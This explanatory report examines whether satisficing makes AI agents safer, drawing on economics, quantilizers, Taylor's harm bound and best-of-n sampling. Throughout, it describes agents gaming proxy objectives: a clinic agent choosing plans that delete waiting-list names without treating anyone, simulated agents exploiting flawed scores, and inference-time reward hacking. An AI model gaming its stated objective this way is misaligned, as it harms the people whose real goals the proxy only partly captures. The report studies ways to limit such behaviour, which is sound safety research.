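# Satisficing as a safety measure: optimality under deliberation costs and pressure on the stated objective

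## What a satisficer is, and the two claims made about it

A satisficer looks through its options until it finds one that is good enough, then takes it. The word "satisfice" combines "satisfy" and "suffice". Economists and psychologists have studied satisficing since the 1950s, mostly to explain how people and firms decide when they cannot compare every option. AI safety researchers later took an interest because an AI system that settles for good enough may be less likely to find strange, extreme and unintended ways of scoring well. Economists have shown that satisficing can be optimal when the time and effort of thinking are taken into account, and some people think this refutes the safety argument.

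Suppose a clinic asks a software agent to shorten its waiting list. The agent drafts plans one at a time. A scoring program forecasts how much each plan would shorten the list and converts the forecast into a number from 0 to 100. This number is the *stated objective*, U, and the agent judges plans only by it. The clinic wants patients to get treatment sooner. This is the *intended objective*, V, which U captures only partly. A plan that removes names from the list without treating anyone is an *exploit*, because it scores 100 on U but does terribly on V.

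The *base distribution* is the mix of plans the agent would produce if scores played no part in its choice. Most of these plans are ordinary. Suppose that one draft in a thousand is an exploit and that the scores of all the others are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A *satisficer* with a *threshold*, R, of 90 drafts plans until one scores at least 90, then takes that plan. About one draft in ten meets the threshold (this share is the *acceptance rate*, q), so the satisficer needs ten drafts on average. A *maximizer* would draft as many plans as it could, say a thousand, and take the one with the highest score.

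Drafting a plan takes computing time and keeps someone waiting. The *deliberation cost*, c, is what the agent loses by finding and scoring one more plan, measured in the same units as U. Suppose it is half a point. The agent must now choose both which plan to take and how long to keep looking. These two choices make up the *whole decision problem*, and the agent's result is the score of the chosen plan minus half a point for every plan drafted.

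### Simon's house seller

The rule is much older than its use in AI. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticized the economists' model in which a chooser attaches a payoff to every possible outcome and computes the best option. He saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity. In his own model, the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one.

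Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both acceptable, but a rational seller would want the higher one. Of Simon's answers to this objection, the most useful here is that the seller may never have both offers at once. Offers arrive one after another, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he hears the next. Satisficing can also save a great deal of effort. For two middle-game chess positions, Simon put the number of legal continuations over the next sixteen moves at about 10<sup>24</sup>. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

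Simon named the procedure only in a follow-up paper in 1956, according to *Satisficing*, a literature survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022). The survey reduces his model to two elements, search and a threshold, which psychologists call an aspiration level and economists call a reservation value. The chooser sets the aspiration level and searches until an option meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the chooser changes the level and continues searching.

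The source of the threshold matters a great deal. A *fixed threshold* is a number, such as 90, that a designer picks and leaves alone. A *cost-derived threshold* is one that somebody, possibly the agent itself, computes as optimal given the cost of deliberating. Simon came close to the second kind in an appendix, where he worked out the acceptance price that maximizes the expected sale price of the house. His calculation includes no charge for searching, but the seller must sell by a set date. Simon pointed out that the seller would need almost complete information about future offers to calculate this price. He thought real sellers start high, watch what people offer, and adjust.

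### Goodhart's law

The safety argument for stopping early starts from Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) uses the term *Goodhart effect* for cases where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. This report uses the term for the resulting loss, which is whatever the clinic loses in V because the agent selected on U.

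The *regressional* form comes from noise. Some of the scoring program's forecasts are too high and some too low, so a plan with a very high score is probably good, but its forecast is probably also too high. Suppose the true benefits and the forecasting errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A plan that scores 20 points above average then has an expected benefit only 10 points above average, with forecasting error expected to account for the other 10. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable because every inexact measure produces it.

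It can also be quite mild. With bell curves, the plan with the highest score is still the best bet, and the clinic would only lose by taking a lower one. But this depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found only a very weak Goodhart's law for normally distributed errors. But when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

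In the *extremal* form, the relationship holds over the ordinary range of scores and fails at the top. Among plans that score 40, 60 or 80, a shorter list does mean that patients got treatment sooner, so a manager who checked scores against outcomes would find them reliable. Among the highest-scoring plans, the list is short because names are missing from it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relationship can fail at the top. The measure may have been too simple from the start, with errors that grow as selection moves away from familiar cases. Or the relationship may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above its design range.

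They list two further forms, causal and adversarial, in which an intervention or another agent breaks the link between proxy and goal. When the clinic carries out the plan to strike names off a list, it makes such an intervention. But the agent arrives at the plan by selecting among drafts, and the regressional and extremal forms require only selection.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about the regressional form, and that any natural definition wide enough to include it would be very broad. The extremal form matters more for satisficing anyway. If bell-curve noise were the only problem, an agent that stopped at 90 would deliberate less but be no safer.

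### The two claims

Claim A is that the satisficer's policy is optimal for the stated objective minus deliberation costs. Economist Roy Radner's 1970s lecture *Satisficing* gives the standard example. Somebody draws numbers independently from a known distribution, at a constant cost per draw, and wants to maximize the average value of the largest number drawn minus the total cost. The best possible rule is to fix a level in advance and stop at the first number that reaches it. For the clinic's agent, whose drafts cost half a point each, a short formula gives a level of about 90.

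Claim B is that a satisficer puts less optimization pressure on the stated objective than a maximizer does. *Optimization pressure* is how far selection by U moves the choice away from the base distribution. Researchers measure it in bits or nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. An agent that took its first draft without looking at the score would exert none. The satisficer with a threshold of 90 in effect picks at random from the top tenth of the base distribution. A *quantilizer* does this by design, ranking the base distribution by U and picking at random from the top fraction q.

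The numbers for the clinic show both claims at work.

| Rule | Average score of the chosen plan | Drafts examined, on average | Score minus deliberation cost | Chance that the plan is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first draft | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Stop at 80 | 90 | 5 | 88 | 0.5% |
| Stop at 90 | 95 | 10 | 90 | 1% |
| Stop at 95 | 98 | 20 | 88 | 2% |
| Stop at 99 | 99.5 | 91 | 54 | 9% |
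| Best of 13 | 93 | 13 | 86 | 1.3% |
| Best of 1,000 | almost 100 | 1,000 | −400 | 63% |

Stopping at 90 gives the highest score after costs, as claim A requires. It beats the best rule that examines a fixed number of drafts and takes the top one, which examines 13 and scores 86 after costs. On claim B, the satisficer at 90 picks an exploit about one time in a hundred, while the maximizer with a thousand drafts picks one more than half the time.

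Both claims need qualifying. Radner warned that in some fairly simple search problems, no aspiration level gives the optimal policy, even if the searcher revises it in light of everything seen so far. Artinger and colleagues find that optimal search rules often take the form of satisficing, but in the models they have in mind, the searcher knows the relevant probabilities. When nobody can list the possible outcomes, there is no optimum for the rule to match. Simon similarly wrote in 1955 that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if the costs of search were measurable in the same units as the payoff, but that the chooser does not in general know these costs.

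Claim B is only comparative. A threshold is also a way of selecting, and Manheim and Garrabrant use one as their basic model of selection pressure, in which the regulator admits every state whose measured value clears a cutoff and excludes the rest. So a satisficer exerts some pressure, and with a high enough threshold it exerts a lot. The claim also assumes a maximizer that looks at many options. A maximizer that stops after 13 drafts is hardly more likely than the satisficer to pick an exploit.

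Claim A ranks one policy against others under a particular way of scoring the whole decision problem. Claim B compares two distributions, the plans the agent would have produced anyway and the plans it ends up choosing. The deliberation cost appears only in claim A. Suppose this cost rises from half a point to two points per draft while the designer keeps the threshold at 90. The agent still picks from the top tenth, and one choice in a hundred is still an exploit, so the pressure it exerts is unchanged. But claim A is no longer true of this agent, because its policy now nets about 75 points and a threshold of 80 would net 80.

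Neither claim refers to the intended objective, V. Claim B bears on safety only through Goodhart's law, which connects pressure on U with losses in V.

One argument moves from claim A to the conclusion that satisficing adds no safety, but it uses "maximizer" in two senses. The argument is that satisficing is just optimization of the whole decision problem (call this *the reduction*), so a satisficer is only a maximizer that accounts for deliberation costs, and maximizers are what safety researchers were worried about in the first place. In simple cases like Radner's, the reduction is a theorem. But it shows that a satisficer is a maximizer in the sense that its policy scores highest on U minus costs, while the safety worry is about an agent that pushes its choice of plan far into the upper tail of U. With drafts at half a point each, the clinic's agent is a maximizer in the first sense, and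 it picks an exploit about one time in a hundred.

Three views of satisficing start from these claims. Economists who study search see a satisficer as an optimizer that accounts for the time and effort of deliberating, which determine its threshold. Safety researchers who work on milder optimization judge an agent by the pressure it puts on the stated objective, whatever its reason for stopping. A third, more pessimistic view is that low pressure does not last, because an agent that needs only a good enough result has no reason not to get it by building a maximizer or becoming one.

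## The view that a satisficer is an optimizer who pays for deliberation

Writers outside economics also tie satisficing to the cost of searching further. The essay *Herbert Simon’s satisficing life* (2011) explains satisficing as a way of taking the cost of more information into account when choosing a restaurant, a university or a product to promote. *Boundedly Rational Decision-Making under Certainty and Uncertainty* (2016) describes Simon's threshold as a goal, set in advance, for deciding when to stop incurring deliberation costs. If this is a threshold's purpose, some thresholds serve it better than others, and a satisficer with the best one is optimizing.

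### Simon's acceptance prices

Simon was the first to work out such a threshold, according to Artinger and colleagues. In the appendix to Simon's 1955 paper, a house seller sets an acceptance price each day. If any offers exceed it, he takes the highest. Otherwise he sets a new price the next day. Simon found that the expected sale price is highest when each day's acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day and sets all his later prices optimally.

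The seller can find these prices by working backwards from the last day. Suppose one offer arrives each day, and any amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely. On the last day he has to accept whatever he is offered, which will be $15,000 on average. On the day before, he should therefore refuse anything under $15,000. Half the time he will get an offer above that, worth $17,500 on average, and half the time he will wait and get $15,000 on average. With two days left he can expect $16,250 on average, so with three days left he should refuse anything less than that. With four days left, he should refuse anything under about $16,950.

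The seller has a threshold each day and takes the first offer that meets it, so he looks like a satisficer, but the thresholds come from a maximization. They fall as the last day approaches because fewer offers are still to come. Searching carries no charge, so something else has to end the search. Simon mentioned falling prices, a high enough interest rate, or a day on which the seller is willing to take a guaranteed price.

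Simon presented the appendix as an example of rationality at more than one level. A person can choose rationally within certain limits and can also set those limits rationally. He wrote that comparing the rationality of two procedures usually requires constructing a broader criterion that covers both. The reduction uses U minus deliberation costs as that criterion. In 1972 Simon remarked more directly that a rule for the amount of search can turn satisficing into optimizing.

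Artinger and colleagues credit the economist George Stigler with popularizing search in economics in 1961, with an emphasis on optimal search. Statisticians were also developing the theory of optimal stopping, which concerns when someone who sees options one after another should stop looking. They often found that the searcher should continue until an option reaches a certain level of utility. Economists adopted this approach in the 1970s, using reservation prices as the thresholds.

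Thresholds can be optimal even when search is free and the searcher knows very little. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the best. She can rank the candidates she has seen but doesn't know how good candidates tend to be. Her best policy is to interview the first 37 percent without hiring anyone, use the best of them as her threshold, and hire the first later candidate who exceeds it.

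Economists have also returned to Simon's house seller. Merlo, Ortalo-Magné and Rust (2013) solved the problem of a homeowner who wants the highest possible price after transaction costs and can change the list price every week. Their solution includes a series of reservation prices that determine which offers to accept. They estimated the model from the complete transaction histories of 780 homes in England.

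### Deriving the threshold

The reduction is easiest to prove when every look costs the same. Dean (2017) proves it for a car buyer in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of slides for economics students at Columbia University. The buyer has seen a pretty good car, and there are a thousand others in the lot. She has to look at a car to learn how good it is, but one look is enough. Each look costs her c. The cars' scores are independent draws from a distribution, F, that she knows. She can go back to any car she has already seen.

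When only one car is left unseen, she can stop and get the best score so far, y, or pay c to see the last car's score, z. If z is higher than y, she gains the difference. Otherwise she keeps the old car and gains nothing. Her average gain from looking is E[max(z − y, 0)], where E means the average over the scores that F might produce. She should look if this gain is greater than c. What she has spent on earlier looks makes no difference, because she can't get it back either way.

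The gain shrinks as y rises, because fewer cars beat a better one and those that do beat it by less. So there is one score at which the gain from another look exactly equals its cost. This is the optimal threshold, R:

E[max(z − R, 0)] = c

With one car left, the buyer should look if her best score is below R and stop if it is above.

Now suppose two cars are left. If her best score is below R, she should look, because looking at one car and then stopping is already worth the cost. If her best score is R or more, it will still be R or more after the next look, and she will stop then. Continuing would therefore mean exactly one more look, which isn't worth c to somebody who already has R, so she should stop now. The same argument works for three cars, then four, and so on up to a thousand.

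This is why R does not depend on how many options remain, even though the best of a thousand cars is probably better than the best of ten. The buyer pays for each look separately, and the next car has the same chance of being an improvement whether nine or 999 others remain after it.

The proof also shows why the rule is to take the first option at or above R. The buyer keeps looking only while every car she has seen is below R, so the car that ends her search is always the one she has just looked at. Being able to go back to an earlier car helps her only if she runs out of cars, in which case she takes the best one she has seen. Dean writes that this "sounds exactly like satisficing".

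The threshold has another property, which makes it easier to interpret. If the supply of options never runs out, the expected net value of the whole search is R itself. To see this, call the expected net value W. The buyer pays c and sees a score, z. She can take z or go on, and if she goes on she is back where she started, with prospects worth W. She takes whichever is greater, so

W = E[max(z, W)] − c

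Subtracting W from both sides and moving c across gives E[max(z − W, 0)] = c. This is the equation for R, so W = R.

Simon's seller also rejected any offer worth less than continuing to wait. The lowest price he would accept fell because each refusal brought him closer to the deadline. The car buyer has no deadline, so the value of continuing is the same after every refusal and her threshold doesn't change.

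### A worked example

Suppose every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A draw beats R with probability 1 − R, and when it does, it beats R by half of 1 − R on average. Multiplying the two gives the gain from one more look, (1 − R)²/2. Setting this equal to c and solving gives

R = 1 − √(2c)

If each draw costs c = 0.02, the threshold R = 1 − √(2c) is 0.8. One draw in five reaches 0.8, so the search takes five draws on average and costs 0.1. The accepted option scores between 0.8 and 1, or 0.9 on average. The average net value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which equals the threshold because the accepted option exceeds the threshold, on average, by the average cost of the search.

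Other thresholds do worse. A searcher who stops at 0.7 accepts 0.85 on average, but the shorter search doesn't make up for the lower score, and the net is 0.78. One who stops at 0.9 accepts 0.95 on average but needs an average of ten draws, and nets 0.75. Deciding in advance how many options to examine is worse still, since even the best number, six, nets only about 0.74. Examining fifty options would give a score of about 0.98, but the search would subtract 1, leaving a net of about -0.02.

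With only ten options, the threshold stays at 0.8 and the net value falls slightly, to 0.79, because the searcher sometimes runs out of options before finding one that is good enough. The clinic's threshold comes from the same formula. Half a point on a scale of 100 is 0.005 on a scale of 1, so R is 1 − √0.01, or 0.9.

Deriving the rule lets economists predict how a satisficer's standards will change, which they could not do if they took the threshold as given. Dean lists several predictions, including that if every option improves by the same amount, the threshold should rise by that amount, and that if search costs rise, it should fall. He also warns that the proof needs rather specific assumptions, such as a searcher who learns nothing about F while searching. A buyer who starts out unsure how good the cars are may reasonably lower her standards after seeing ten bad ones.

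A satisficing rule can be worth using even when it isn't the best of all possible rules, and satisficing can still be reduced to optimization in that case, because choosing the best satisficing rule is itself an optimization. In *On Optimal Satisficing: How Simple Policies Can Achieve Excellent Results*, Bearden and Connolly (2008) started from the satisficer instead of the optimizer. They computed the best satisficing policies for a simplified search problem and put bounds on their performance.

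### Satisficing for its own sake

Some satisficers might stop because they have enough, not to save time or effort. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy paper, calls these genuine satisficers. Instrumental satisficers stop early because they have better uses for their time. The paper defends the reduction of satisficing to optimizing by arguing that the case for rational genuine satisficing fails.

Its first example is another house seller, Moe, who has five offers. Each is 20 percent higher than the one before, all of them will stay open, and he cares only about the price. Suppose he takes the fourth. His only reason for choosing it over the third is that it is higher, but the fifth is higher still. Moe could cite something else in the fourth offer's favour, such as friendship with the buyer, but then he is choosing the best offer, with friendship included.

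The philosopher Patricia Greenspan gave a more attractive example. She was on holiday on the Italian Riviera when she had the chance to go to Rome. She would have been happier there, but she was content where she was and stayed. *We Are Optimizers* puts numbers on this. Suppose seven days of holiday are left, a day on the Riviera is worth 10, a day in Rome is worth 12, the journey uses up a day, and the hassle takes away 2. Six days in Rome are then worth 72 − 2 = 70, the same as seven days on the Riviera, so she gave up nothing by staying.

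These numbers are convenient, since with one unit less of hassle Rome would have the higher total and Greenspan's choice would look like genuine satisficing again. But the argument doesn't really depend on them. If resting content has some value of its own, that value belongs in the total, and otherwise it is hard to see why it was a reason to stay.

When options have to be found, as in most real decisions, an optimizer also has to decide how long to search. But it could optimize how long to spend on that decision too, and so on forever. The philosophers David Schmidtz and Alex Michalos have both used arguments like this to claim that the true optimum is out of reach. *We Are Optimizers* replies that satisficers face the same regress, because they have to choose a satisfactory set of options before choosing a satisfactory option from it. In practice, people stop the regress by taking some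 things for granted. The paper argues that for somebody with limited time and other things to do, it is optimal to settle for limits on the search that are good enough.

*We Are Optimizers* extends this argument to cases where nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. For such cases, Barry Schwartz and colleagues recommend choosing the option that will remain satisfactory under the widest range of circumstances. In their example, a student who wants to study biology should prefer a university with three biologists to one with a single biologist, who might leave. But the paper cites work by Moshe Sniedovich showing that this is also a form of optimization, one that guards against the worst case.

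The instrumental half of this view is hardly controversial. The paper quotes a review by the philosopher Goldman, who wrote that everybody accepts instrumental satisficing as rational and that this is "no longer philosophical news", but that the case for genuine satisficing "seems clearly false".

### From the reduction to the safety argument

Some economists go further and treat all limits on rationality in this way. Dean, in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, defines bounded rationality as "optimizing behavior with additional constraints" and gives Stigler's 1961 work as an example. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor heard a more dismissive version, which Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, calls the "hallway syllogism". It holds that bounded rationality amounts to satisficing, that satisficing is simply a theory of search that accounts for the costs of computation,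 and that bounded rationality is therefore "just a minor tweak" on optimal search theory. Bendor reported this argument in 2003 to disagree with it, and Callebaut rejects it too, partly because a chooser with limited abilities may be unable to work out the optimal search.

The argument that satisficing adds no safety has a similar shape. The economists and philosophers who defend the reduction are mostly explaining human choices and don't take this further step. Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, but its parts are familiar, and they fit together as follows:

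1. A satisficer with the optimal threshold follows the policy that maximizes U minus deliberation costs.
2. An agent that follows this policy is a maximizer, whose objective is U minus deliberation costs.
3. Maximizers are dangerous when their objective leaves out things that people care about.
4. U minus deliberation costs leaves out everything that U leaves out.
5. So a satisficer with the optimal threshold has the same dangers as other maximizers.

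The argument is better than it may look, because deliberation costs correct U for computing time and delay but not for the patients whose names disappear from the clinic's waiting list. An agent that maximizes the corrected objective still tries to shorten the list, whether or not anyone gets treated.

The two kinds of agent also can't be distinguished by their behaviour. Suppose a programmer gives one agent the optimal threshold and tells another to maximize U minus half a point per draft. If they see the same drafts in the same order, they will always stop at the same plan. It would be strange to call one safe and the other dangerous because of how the programmer wrote the instruction.

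The agent stops at 90 because further drafts are unlikely to improve the plan enough to justify more deliberation, not because it is cautious. It doesn't treat a score of 100 as a warning sign, so if its first draft happens to be the one that removes names from the list, it will accept that plan immediately. An economist would consider this good luck, since the agent found a high-scoring plan with little deliberation.

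Someone who wants to keep satisficing as a safety measure might reply that the designer should use a fixed threshold and ignore the deliberation cost. The first premise then no longer applies, because the agent isn't maximizing U minus costs. Defenders of the reduction can answer that a fixed threshold close to the optimal one produces nearly the same agent, while one far below it wastes value, at least by the clinic's own measure. In the example where each look costs 0.02, a threshold of 0.5 nets 0.71 when 0.8 was available. Whoever pays for the agent will see that raising the threshold is a simple way to improve its results. A designer who refuses to raise it is, like Moe, turning down a better offer and needs a reason for doing so.

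The designer may have a reason, since U is only a proxy and a higher score may not be a better result. But a defender of the reduction can treat this like Moe's friendship with the buyer. If high scores are suspect, the designer should subtract a penalty for the risk, and the agent should maximize what is left. The threshold would then be optimal for a better objective, and the improvement in safety would come from that objective. On this view, researchers who want safer agents should work on what the agents maximize, and would gain little by telling the agents to stop early.

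## The view that safety depends on the pressure put on the stated objective

A penalty for risk works well if the clinic already knows which plans are risky, but then it could instead have had the scoring program count treatments rather than names on a list. The troublesome exploits are the ones nobody thought of, and a penalty written by the same people will probably miss some of them. A maximizer would then tend to choose plans that score well and that the penalty doesn't cover.

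The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this problem for penalties on side effects in *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. An agent that drives its measured side effects as close to zero as it can puts pressure on the measure, and may break it if the measure has even a subtle flaw. Yudkowsky would like the agent to try less hard. If asked to paint one car pink, it should paint one car and stop, without looking for strange ways to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

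He doesn't think that satisficing guarantees this. Suppose the agent scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. The agent can never be quite sure that it has painted a car, and a 0.9999 chance of success still beats a 0.999 chance, so it may go to extreme lengths for a little more certainty. A threshold on the chance of success is better, because an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance can stop at a modest one. But an extravagant plan with a 0.99999999 chance also passes the threshold.

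The clinic's satisficer follows a more definite rule, because it draws its plans from the base distribution. If extravagant plans are rare among its drafts, they will be fairly rare among its choices too. The threshold determines how much rarer or more common they become, and the effect is easy to calculate.

### Measuring the pressure

Let B(x) be the chance that a draft from the base distribution is plan x, and P(x) the chance that the agent ends up choosing x. The ratio P(x)/B(x) is then the number of times likelier that selection has made the plan. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the plans the agent chooses:

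KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/B(x)]

Pressure is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. An agent that picks at random from the better half of the base distribution exerts one bit of pressure.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to limit how far selection can go. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her 2016 paper on quantilizers, describes quantilization as a formalization of satisficing. The base distribution might consist of the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. If the task is to cure cancer, a maximizer might reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. People hardly ever propose this, so a quantilizer probably won't do it either.

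A satisficer that draws its options independently makes exactly the same choices as a quantilizer with q = P(U ≥ R). The proof takes three lines:

1. The chance that the first k − 1 drafts fail and draft k is a particular acceptable plan x is (1 − q)<sup>k−1</sup>B(x).
2. Adding these chances up over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives P(x) = B(x)/q for every acceptable plan, and P(x) = 0 for the rest.
3. This is a random pick from the top fraction q of the base distribution, which is what a quantilizer makes.

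The ratio P(x)/B(x) is therefore 1/q for every acceptable plan, so the pressure is log(1/q). No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and the search takes 1/q drafts on average. If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.8 gives q = 0.2, an average of five drafts, and a pressure of 1.61 nats (2.3 bits). A threshold of 0.98 gives q = 0.02, fifty drafts, and 3.91 nats (5.6 bits).

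LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But the proof gives a simple way to build one, at least for moderate values of q, by generating drafts and rejecting those below the threshold. With q at one in a billion, this method would need a billion drafts on average, so the builder would have to find a more efficient way to search.

### Taylor's bound on harm

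Let h(x) be the harm that plan x does and that the stated objective leaves out. It is zero for harmless plans and never negative. Because P(x) is at most B(x)/q,

Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(x)h(x)

The left side of Taylor's bound is the expected harm from the agent's choice, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from taking the first draft. Selection can multiply expected harm by at most 5 when q = 0.2, and by at most 50 when q = 0.02.

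For the clinic, the chance of an exploit rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 200 with the lower threshold and one in 20 with the higher one. These figures nearly reach the bound because every exploit scores 100 and always passes. If harmful plans had the same distribution of scores as other plans, selection wouldn't make them more likely.

MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among rules that limit harm in this way. A rule that makes any plan more than 1/q times as likely would break the bound if all the harm lay in that plan, so a rule that respects the bound wherever the harm lies must keep every plan at or below that limit. Quantilizing gets the highest average score under this restriction because it raises the best plans to the limit and drops the rest.

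A defender of the reduction could point out that this makes the quantilizer another kind of maximizer. Arbital similarly describes it as an agent that maximizes its score against an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad. This does not undermine the pressure view, because two agents with the same P cause the same expected harm whatever they maximize, and the quantilizer's P stays within a factor of 1/q of ordinary behaviour.

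The bound's great practical attraction is that somebody could certify it without being able to write down the intended objective, because it holds for every possible h. The certifier needs only q, which can be estimated by counting how many drafts pass, and the average harm from ordinary drafts, which can be estimated from a track record. Suppose the clinic's managers have carried out 3,000 plans drawn from the base distribution, and none did serious harm. They can then be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one such plan in a thousand is seriously harmful. If so, an agent with q = 0.2 will do serious harm less than once in 200 choices, even in ways that nobody imagined. The managers only have to be able to recognize serious harm after it has happened.

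A track record of this kind cannot show that a maximizer is safe if it searches every possible plan. The maximizer may choose a plan that would turn up once in a trillion drafts, and 3,000 harmless plans are no evidence that such a rare plan is harmless.

Other ways of limiting pressure need more information. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that sample several answers from a language model and use a proxy reward to choose among them. As the average number of samples grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then collapsed. The paper's remedy, HedgeTune, finds where to stop, but it needs true reward scores for a set of questions and answers.

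### Choosing q

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) uses Taylor's bound to show that a quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average score minus k/q, where k is the average harm from an ordinary draft, in the same units as the score.

Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 1, and one draft in a thousand does 20 units of harm, so k = 0.02. With q = 0.2, the average score is 0.9 and the worst-case harm is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, so the guarantee is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With q = 0.02, the average score rises to 0.99, but the worst-case harm rises to 1, so the guarantee falls to −0.01. The clinic can then no longer prove that it is better off with the agent's plan than with no plan.

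The best choice of q here is √(2k), or 0.2, which guarantees a result of 1 − √(2k). These formulas match those for a searcher who loses c on each draw, with k in place of c. They match because 1/q is both the average number of drafts and the most by which selection can multiply harm. In the worst case, each draft therefore adds k to the expected harm, just as each draw takes c off the searcher's result. If each draft also takes 0.02 off the clinic's result, the clinic should use q = √(2(c + k)), or about 0.28, and accept anything above 0.72.

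This provides the penalty that the defender of the reduction asked for, but applies it to selection itself. Nobody has to specify which plans to penalize, and faster computers don't reduce the penalty.

The guarantee requires that whatever the score leaves out can only make things worse. Suppose half of all plans have a hidden benefit worth 10 and the other half a hidden harm worth 10. The average is zero, so the clinic's record looks fine. But if the scoring program happens to prefer the harmful half, an agent with q = 0.5 will do 10 units of harm every time. Carey shows that the guarantee weakens as the possible hidden benefits grow, and that if they are unlimited, only imitating the base distribution carries any guarantee. The clinic could avoid the cancellation by recording harms separately from benefits. But if ordinary plans often do a lot of harm along with a lot of good, 1/q times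 the average harm may be too large to be reassuring. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted:

- A car between two hills was supposed to reach a finishing line quickly, but it scored points for being far to the right.
- A one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but it scored points for leaning forward.
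- A pinball player scored points in the usual way, but the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers.

The maximizers got high scores but did badly at the real task. The car sat on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned over and fell. Quantilizers, which learned from the better-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with a plain imitator that learned from all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments support the claim that heavy selection on a bad score is harmful, but they are weaker evidence that a little selection is better than none.

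### Satisficing and best-of-n

Developers of language models often use a simple rule called best-of-n. The model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. By the KL measure, this rule is milder than a satisficer with the same average number of draws, even though it maximizes over a fixed sample.

To calculate the pressure of best-of-n, let u be the share of the base distribution that scores lower than a given answer. Selection makes this answer nu<sup>n−1</sup> times as likely, since any of the n draws may produce it and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives a pressure of ln n − (n − 1)/n. A satisficer that makes n draws on average has q = 1/n, so its pressure is ln n. At n = 50, the pressure is 3.91 nats for the satisficer and 2.93 for best-of-n.

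Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-n, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound, so best-of-n may apply even less pressure than the formula gives. If a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the pressure can never exceed ln 2, however many samples the developer draws. The formula is close to exact when each answer is so unlikely that the samples rarely include the same one twice.

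The satisficer puts more pressure on the stated objective because it uses its draws where they raise the score most. Best-of-50 always stops after 50 draws, and about 36 percent of the time its best answer still scores below 0.98. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.98 keeps drawing until an answer reaches that score, so it stops early when it is lucky and continues past 50 draws when it is not. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, calculated that with evenly spread scores and N draws on average, stopping at a threshold yields an average score of 1 − 1/(2N), against N/(N + 1) for best-of-N. No other rule with the same average number of draws yields a higher average score than the threshold rule.

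| Rule | Draws, on average | Average score | Pressure in nats | Most that any option's chance can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 5 |
| Best of 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 5 |
| Stop at 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 3.91 | 50 |
| Best of 50 | 50 | 0.98 | 2.93 | 50 |
| Stop at 0.961 | 25.5 | 0.98 | 3.24 | 25.5 |

The last column matters for Taylor's bound, which depends on the largest ratio rather than the average logarithm. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds on best-of-n for a family of divergences that includes KL. For the divergence in that family that depends only on the largest ratio, the bound for best-of-n is ln n, the same as for the satisficer. Both rules therefore multiply the probability of choosing an exploit that outscores everything else by about the same factor. In the clinic's case, with 50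 draws, both rules choose an exploit about one time in 20.

The comparison changes if the designer wants a particular score instead of a particular number of draws. A satisficer needs only 25.5 draws on average to match the average score of best-of-50. Its KL pressure is still about 0.3 nats higher, but it makes no option more than 25.5 times as likely, so it chooses one of the clinic's exploits about one time in 40, compared with one in 20 for best-of-50. This is an advantage if the danger lies at the very top of the scale, and the KL figure alone does not reflect it.

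Stopping at a threshold also saves draws with real language models. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) built a sampler that stops at a cost-derived threshold, which it estimates as it goes because it doesn't know the distribution of rewards. On two standard sets of prompts, it matched the reward of best-of-N with 15 to 35 percent fewer answers. Their aim was to save computation, not to improve safety.

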